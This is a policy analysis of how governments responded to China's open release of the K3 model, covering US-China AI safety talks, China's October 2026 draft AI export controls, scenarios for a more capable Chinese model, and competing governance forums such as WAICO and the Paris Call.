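There is much less public record of how other governments responded to K3. The European Union's rules for powerful general-purpose models apply to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. Ball wondered whether the EU's AI Office or California's attorney general would try to make Moonshot comply with their rules. Mowshowitz presumed that Moonshot wouldn't comply and that neither authority would do anything about it for now, though he saw some risk for companies that use K3 commercially. There is no sign that either authority has acted.

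If Washington had banned Chinese models so soon after the withdrawal of Fable in June, European companies would also have become more aware of how much they depend on both the United States and China.

Governments in the Global South responded mainly to WAICO, which several more of them joined in late July, and apparently said little about K3. Trump and Xi had already discussed AI regulation at a summit in May, before the Shanghai conference, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). That timing weakens a claim by Chinese commentators, reported by Asia Times, that Washington asked for talks on AI because it feared losing the race, particularly after China formed partnerships with 28 countries at the conference.

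Experts told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the proposed US ban on Chinese AI models reflected American anxiety over a fading monopoly and would not stop China's progress (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi's planned 24 September visit to Washington went ahead and lasted three days. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

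The White House published the details late on Friday 25 September. The two countries would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. His account mentions no agreement on open-weight models or distillation, although observers had expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda.

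The channel was still a plan on November 10th, when Bessent said that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods of testing AI and create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could be the most useful part. If American and Chinese testers measured hacking ability in the same way, for example, their governments would at least be arguing about the same numbers when a Chinese laboratory next published a strong model.

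Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They were friendly in public, but Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

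At the same summit, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Four months after Xi asked for a global framework based on consensus, Trump was willing to make limited agreements with China but not to join that framework.

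## China's export limits and WAICO's progress, July to December 2026

Nine days before Xi praised openness in Shanghai, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Z.ai about how to limit foreigners' access to the country's best AI models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the talks began in June, the state planning agency also took part, and officials considered limits on open models as well as closed ones.

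They had decided nothing by late July. The only written plan known to outsiders was an unofficial one from a round table of legal scholars. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but no longer took future releases for granted.

The talks began in June, a month before K3's launch, so the launch can't have prompted them. That same month, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Either event could have made Chinese officials think harder about what their own companies were giving away, though this is a guess.

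The talks make Xi's line on open source harder to interpret. On a podcast after the speech, ChinaTalk's staff disagreed about his message to Chinese developers. Lily Ottinger thought he was reassuring them. Researchers she had met in China believe in open source on principle ("this is in our blood"), and some wonder whether the state will turn on them as it turned on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Aqib Zakaria, more cynically, suspected that some companies wanted to close their models and that Xi was telling them not to.

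Near the end, Xi quoted an old saying about adapting to circumstances, which Irene Zhang traced to the *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, a record of an 81 BC court debate about whether to abolish the state monopolies on the two goods. Zhang saw a parallel with AI, which in China is largely in private hands while the state works out how much to take from it.

### Three scenarios for a stronger model

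A few days after K3's launch, the same writers published three scenarios for what Beijing would do about a Chinese model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos.

In Zakaria's "Let It Rip", nothing changes. A company publishes the model just as Moonshot published K3, perhaps with a short delay before it releases the weights. The government has no system for noticing that this model is different, and officials write a policy only after the damage is done. Ottinger thinks this is likely if Beijing relies on the laboratories to raise the alarm. She has talked to Chinese researchers, and her impression is that they meet the legal safety requirements and think no further about safety because they are short of computing power.

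Such a release might turn out fine. Schneider gave three reasons on ChinaTalk: running the model takes expensive hardware, cloud companies could refuse to serve criminals, and defenders might use the same models to repair software faster than attackers can exploit it. In that case, Zakaria thinks China would win a lot of goodwill, since many users resent the filters on Fable 5 and would be getting a similar model without them. But he doesn't find the hardware argument very reassuring, because many organisations can afford a couple of million dollars, and so can any rich person with bad intentions.

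If it went badly, China would be among the victims. Zhang pointed out that hackers regularly break into Chinese government systems and that scammers in Myanmar want more Chinese personal data. Schneider thought leaked secrets would worry the leadership most. In 2012, newspaper reports about money and elite politicians were enough to change Beijing's attitude toward letting the public read foreign news. Ottinger gave the example of a cyberattack that shuts down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor in a country such as Pakistan. That would hurt China's standing in the countries it is courting through WAICO.

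Ottinger's own scenario, "China's Glasswing", is named after the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders first. In the scenario, someone notices the danger in advance, and an official says in a speech that testing must come before release. The laboratories take this as a signal to check their own models for dangerous abilities and bring in ministries and other companies before they publish anything.

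In Zhang's "Black Box", the government keeps an exceptional model for its own use, lets the company publish only a weakened version, and partly nationalises the laboratory. Zhang argues that hiding its best model need not reduce China's influence abroad, because Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance could still compete if the state took Moonshot's next model. She also found a hint in the internet regulator's October 2025 guidance on AI for government agencies. It forbids officials to enter state secrets into models that are not cleared for them, which implies that some models are.

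Schneider, Ottinger and Zakaria each gave the Black Box a 15% chance, which leaves 85% for the other two scenarios combined if the three cover every possibility. Zakaria doubts it will happen because Moonshot would have to tell the government that its next model was different, officials would have to believe it, and they would then have to reverse everything Xi had just said. Schneider also put the question to several AI models. DeepSeek's model gave the Black Box 30% and Kimi gave it 45%, but these estimates are not evidence of Beijing's plans.

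### The odds on K3, and on an open Mythos

Mowshowitz's estimates concern a more immediate question, whether K3 itself was too dangerous to publish. His 10% chance of regret and 2% chance of a serious mistake are one person's subjective odds, and it is hard to say what evidence would show whether they are right. In the hacking tests, K3 did well at some kinds of attack and badly at others, so the results give some support to both sides.

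A 2% risk that is easy to accept once adds up as laboratories keep publishing models. If ten releases each carried an independent 2% risk of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. The real risks are neither equal nor independent, because each new model is stronger than the last and defenders learn from each one. Leaving the decision to Moonshot or Beijing is also a problem, because they get the revenue and prestige from an open release while everyone shares the risk.

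It's too early to say whether releasing K3 was a mistake. No well-known attack has been attributed to K3 so far, but that is weak evidence that it wasn't, because victims can rarely tell which model an attacker ran on a private server.

Mowshowitz also forecast an open Mythos-class model by the end of 2026, which followed fairly directly from the capability gap. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a Chinese model six months behind would match it in early October, and one eight months behind in early December. With less than four weeks of the year left, no laboratory has clearly released one. Z.ai's most likely candidate, GLM-5.5, has been delayed to 2027, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro appears to be only slightly better than K3.

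The forecast will probably come true a few months later than predicted. The best evidence that it already has is that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked second on Artificial Analysis' hacking index in October. But open models have tended to lag furthest on long attacks, so that ranking does not show that V4.1 Flash could do what Mythos does.

### The draft of 16 October

Since 2001, China has kept a list of technologies that companies may not freely export. The list has two parts, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Nobody may export technologies in the first part under any circumstances. Exporting those in the second, much longer part requires official permission. When the government added battery technologies in July 2025, CSET took it as a sign that the government was confident China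 led the world in them.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export limits on 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. In the Commerce Ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026), the AI entries fall under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also lists chip design among the targets.

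The technical thresholds are in an annex. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese current-affairs magazine, lists the main ones. The table combines them with the two hacking entries the ministry singled out.

| Technology | No export at all | Export only with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; or trained with at least 10²⁶ operations; or with at least 2 trillion parameters; or among the world's ten best |
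| Agents | High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Among others, agents that can plan 20 or more steps, coordinate 60 or more agents at once, or use 200 or more outside tools, with minimum success rates for each |
| Hacking | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps to find weaknesses in software |

"Core data" is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, covering national security and the foundations of the economy, and "important data" is the class below it. A model that meets any one of the four conditions needs permission. The draft names no models, but some current ones already meet at least one condition. Chan (2026) points out in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro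 has only 1.6 trillion but counts as one of the world's ten best models.

The top-ten condition will probably matter most. Developers are making smaller models more capable, so a limit on size alone would miss some of the strongest. But a company cannot be sure in advance where its model will rank, and a model can drop out of the top ten because a competitor in California has released a better one.

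The limits do not apply to most of the ways Chinese companies serve foreigners. In published answers the same day, the ministry's spokesperson said the test was whether restricted technology moves out of China. When a customer in Brazil sends text to K3 through an app or a programming interface, the technology stays on Moonshot's servers, so this is not an export. A small version that runs on someone's own device is not an export either. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers is an export, but a Chinese company that installs one on its own cloud abroad gets simplified treatment.

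The rules also put few limits on open models. They exempt any technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For new open-source releases, the ministry promises "automatic licensing", which lets a company go ahead almost immediately after declaring the export. The same treatment applies to joint research abroad, having chips made abroad and taking part in writing international standards. Chinese engineers who want to bring a protocol for AI agents to a standards meeting will therefore have little trouble getting permission, which helps the government in its aim of influencing those standards.

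### Why Beijing wanted the rules

The ministry gave safety as its main reason. Its spokesperson spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" and of keeping AI under human control, both phrases from Xi's speech, and described hacking tools that terrorists or criminals might obtain. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as a move in the competition with Washington, although the ministry denied aiming it at any country. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that it could be a response to Western rules on technological sovereignty.

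The details suggest Beijing worried most about losing companies and know-how. 荣 traces the draft largely to Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese team launched in the spring of 2025. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Researchers at Fudan University call shedding a Chinese identity in this way before a sale "going abroad by taking a bath". Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks of the announcement. In April 2026 the planning agency prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus said it was independent again.

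Beijing had to use its powers over foreign investment to stop the Manus deal after the parties had agreed to it. With a technology list, it can tell founders beforehand what they may not sell. The registration conditions in the October announcement fit this purpose well. Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies.

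In Shanghai, Xi had asked countries not to overstretch the idea of national security, but his Commerce Ministry was now citing national security to restrict models by size and rank. The draft was milder than the American order of June in one respect, because it did not restrict foreigners' use of models over the internet. The American order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models even that way.

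### What a successor to K3 would have to do

Suppose Moonshot finishes a model in 2027, called K4 here, with 3 trillion parameters and abilities a little ahead of K3's. It wants to publish the weights. If the draft became final in its present form, Moonshot would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Check the training data.** If any of it were core data, Moonshot could not export the model at all. Ordinary web pages, books and code should not raise this problem, but data from a Chinese ministry or hospital might.
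2. **Compare the model with the thresholds.** At 3 trillion parameters, K4 is over the limit of 2 trillion, so it needs permission. It would probably be in the world's top ten as well.
3. **Start selling access.** Moonshot can offer K4 through its website, app and programming interface immediately, because none of these counts as an export.
4. **Apply for an automatic licence.** K4 is not yet public, so the exemption for public technology does not apply. Moonshot declares the release and, if the ministry keeps its promise, has its licence quickly.
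5. **Publish the weights.** After that, the technology is public, and the controls no longer apply to it.

The limit on computing power would probably not affect K4. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, that is about 6.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a model of that size would reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations only after about 160 trillion tokens. Laboratories have usually reported training on tens of trillions. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but K4 could be well under this limit and still need a licence because of its size.

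Moonshot would hardly have to change how it releases models. It sold access to K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights, which would be enough time to get an automatic licence.

Moonshot's licence for K3 could complicate this because it requires large cloud companies to sign a separate agreement before they rent the model out. Such an agreement with an American company looks like licensing technology for use abroad, which is one of the grounds for registration. Moonshot could reply that the weights are already public, and the published answers don't settle the point. 荣 assumes that the open versions of K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max are exempt in the same way as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro has the much simpler MIT licence.

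The draft's ban on exporting AI that generates and mutates malicious code could be a bigger obstacle, because automatic licensing does not cover prohibited technology. The ministry probably meant specialised attack tools, but a general model as capable as Mythos could also write malicious code, and an official who wanted to stop its release could argue that the ban applied. Beijing could therefore use these rules, rather than a new law, to carry out the sudden clampdown that Mowshowitz predicts.

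### Registration, and the position in December

A lighter version of the process began immediately. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies on the Ministry of Commerce's website, including exports already under way. The ministry asks for the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected price. These requirements suit a sale to one customer better than an open release, which is free and available to anyone in the world. Companies must also decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

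DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced on 22 October that the two had obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). If that is right, the procedure is quick, at least for well-known companies. The wording suggests that the ministry expects companies to approach it before they release a model openly.

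The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. By early December the ministries had apparently not issued a final list, so the interim registration still applied. K3 is unaffected because anyone has been able to download it since July.

For now this is closest to Zakaria's "Let It Rip", with a registration requirement added. Officials will hear about a major release beforehand, which partly answers his objection that nobody in government would know about a dangerous model in advance. But the registration details listed in the announcement are commercial and include no test of whether the model can break into a network or help make a weapon. If the ministry started asking for such tests before granting a licence, China would have something like Ottinger's Glasswing, since it already has the office and the procedure and mainly lacks testers.

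### WAICO after July

WAICO grew quickly to 37 signatories by the end of July, but no further signatures are known since then. After China ratified the Agreement on 6 November, its foreign ministry said it looked forward to more countries joining.

No other ratification is known. Until two more countries ratify, WAICO formally has no Council and no Secretariat to employ staff, so it cannot have adopted any standards or programmes of its own. The delay isn't a sign of failure, since parliaments often take a year or more to ratify a treaty and even the host country took almost four months. But there has been little evidence since July that K3 is bringing a rush of new members.

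The most concrete benefit of WAICO membership so far comes from the export rules. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson promised "more facilitation and support" for technology exports that members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together.

This promise makes little difference for open models or access over the internet, which are easy for everyone to get, but it matters for closed models. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, for example, has more than 2 trillion parameters and unpublished weights, so Baidu would need permission to install it on a foreign government's servers. Kenya, a WAICO founder, could expect an easier process than Nigeria, which was not among the 37 founders. The ministry hasn't said how much easier the process would be.

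Chatham House argued that good Chinese models would draw countries towards WAICO, but open models give countries little reason to join, because they can download K3 without being members. If China restricts a technology, it can offer members access that other countries can't freely get. The export controls may therefore attract more members to WAICO than K3 did, particularly if Chinese companies start to keep their best models closed.

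### Other forums

China also competes with the UN to host talks on AI governance. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state, which gives it far more legitimacy than WAICO, though neither can make binding rules.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. China did not sign, although in Paris in 2025 it had backed a call for closer coordination. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign either.

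| Forum | Who takes part | What it offers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 37 governments | Training, shared technology, common standards | Signed; only China's ratification known |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members; others can send submissions | Discussion | First session held in July |
| Paris Call | 6 governments, 10 companies | Outside testing, alerts about incidents | Signed; no deadlines |
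| UN secretary-general's proposal | All countries, if they agree | A framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | Proposed on 23 November |

WAICO has six times as many governments as the Paris Call. But the Paris Call includes two of the companies that build the most advanced models, and their promises, though loose, apply directly to those models. WAICO's members other than China mostly buy or borrow AI. They could agree on common standards for what they buy, which would affect Chinese suppliers, but they have no such influence over OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither group includes the American government.

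On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call came closest to Xi's request for an early framework with an important role for the UN, and Chinese diplomats can fairly present it as support.

The proposal would also require more of China than WAICO does. Guterres wants independent oversight, and letting an inspector examine Moonshot's next model before its release would go well beyond anything in the October draft. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to find out whether Beijing would accept such oversight and whether Trump would take part. Trump rejected global rules while in Shenzhen, four days before the proposal.
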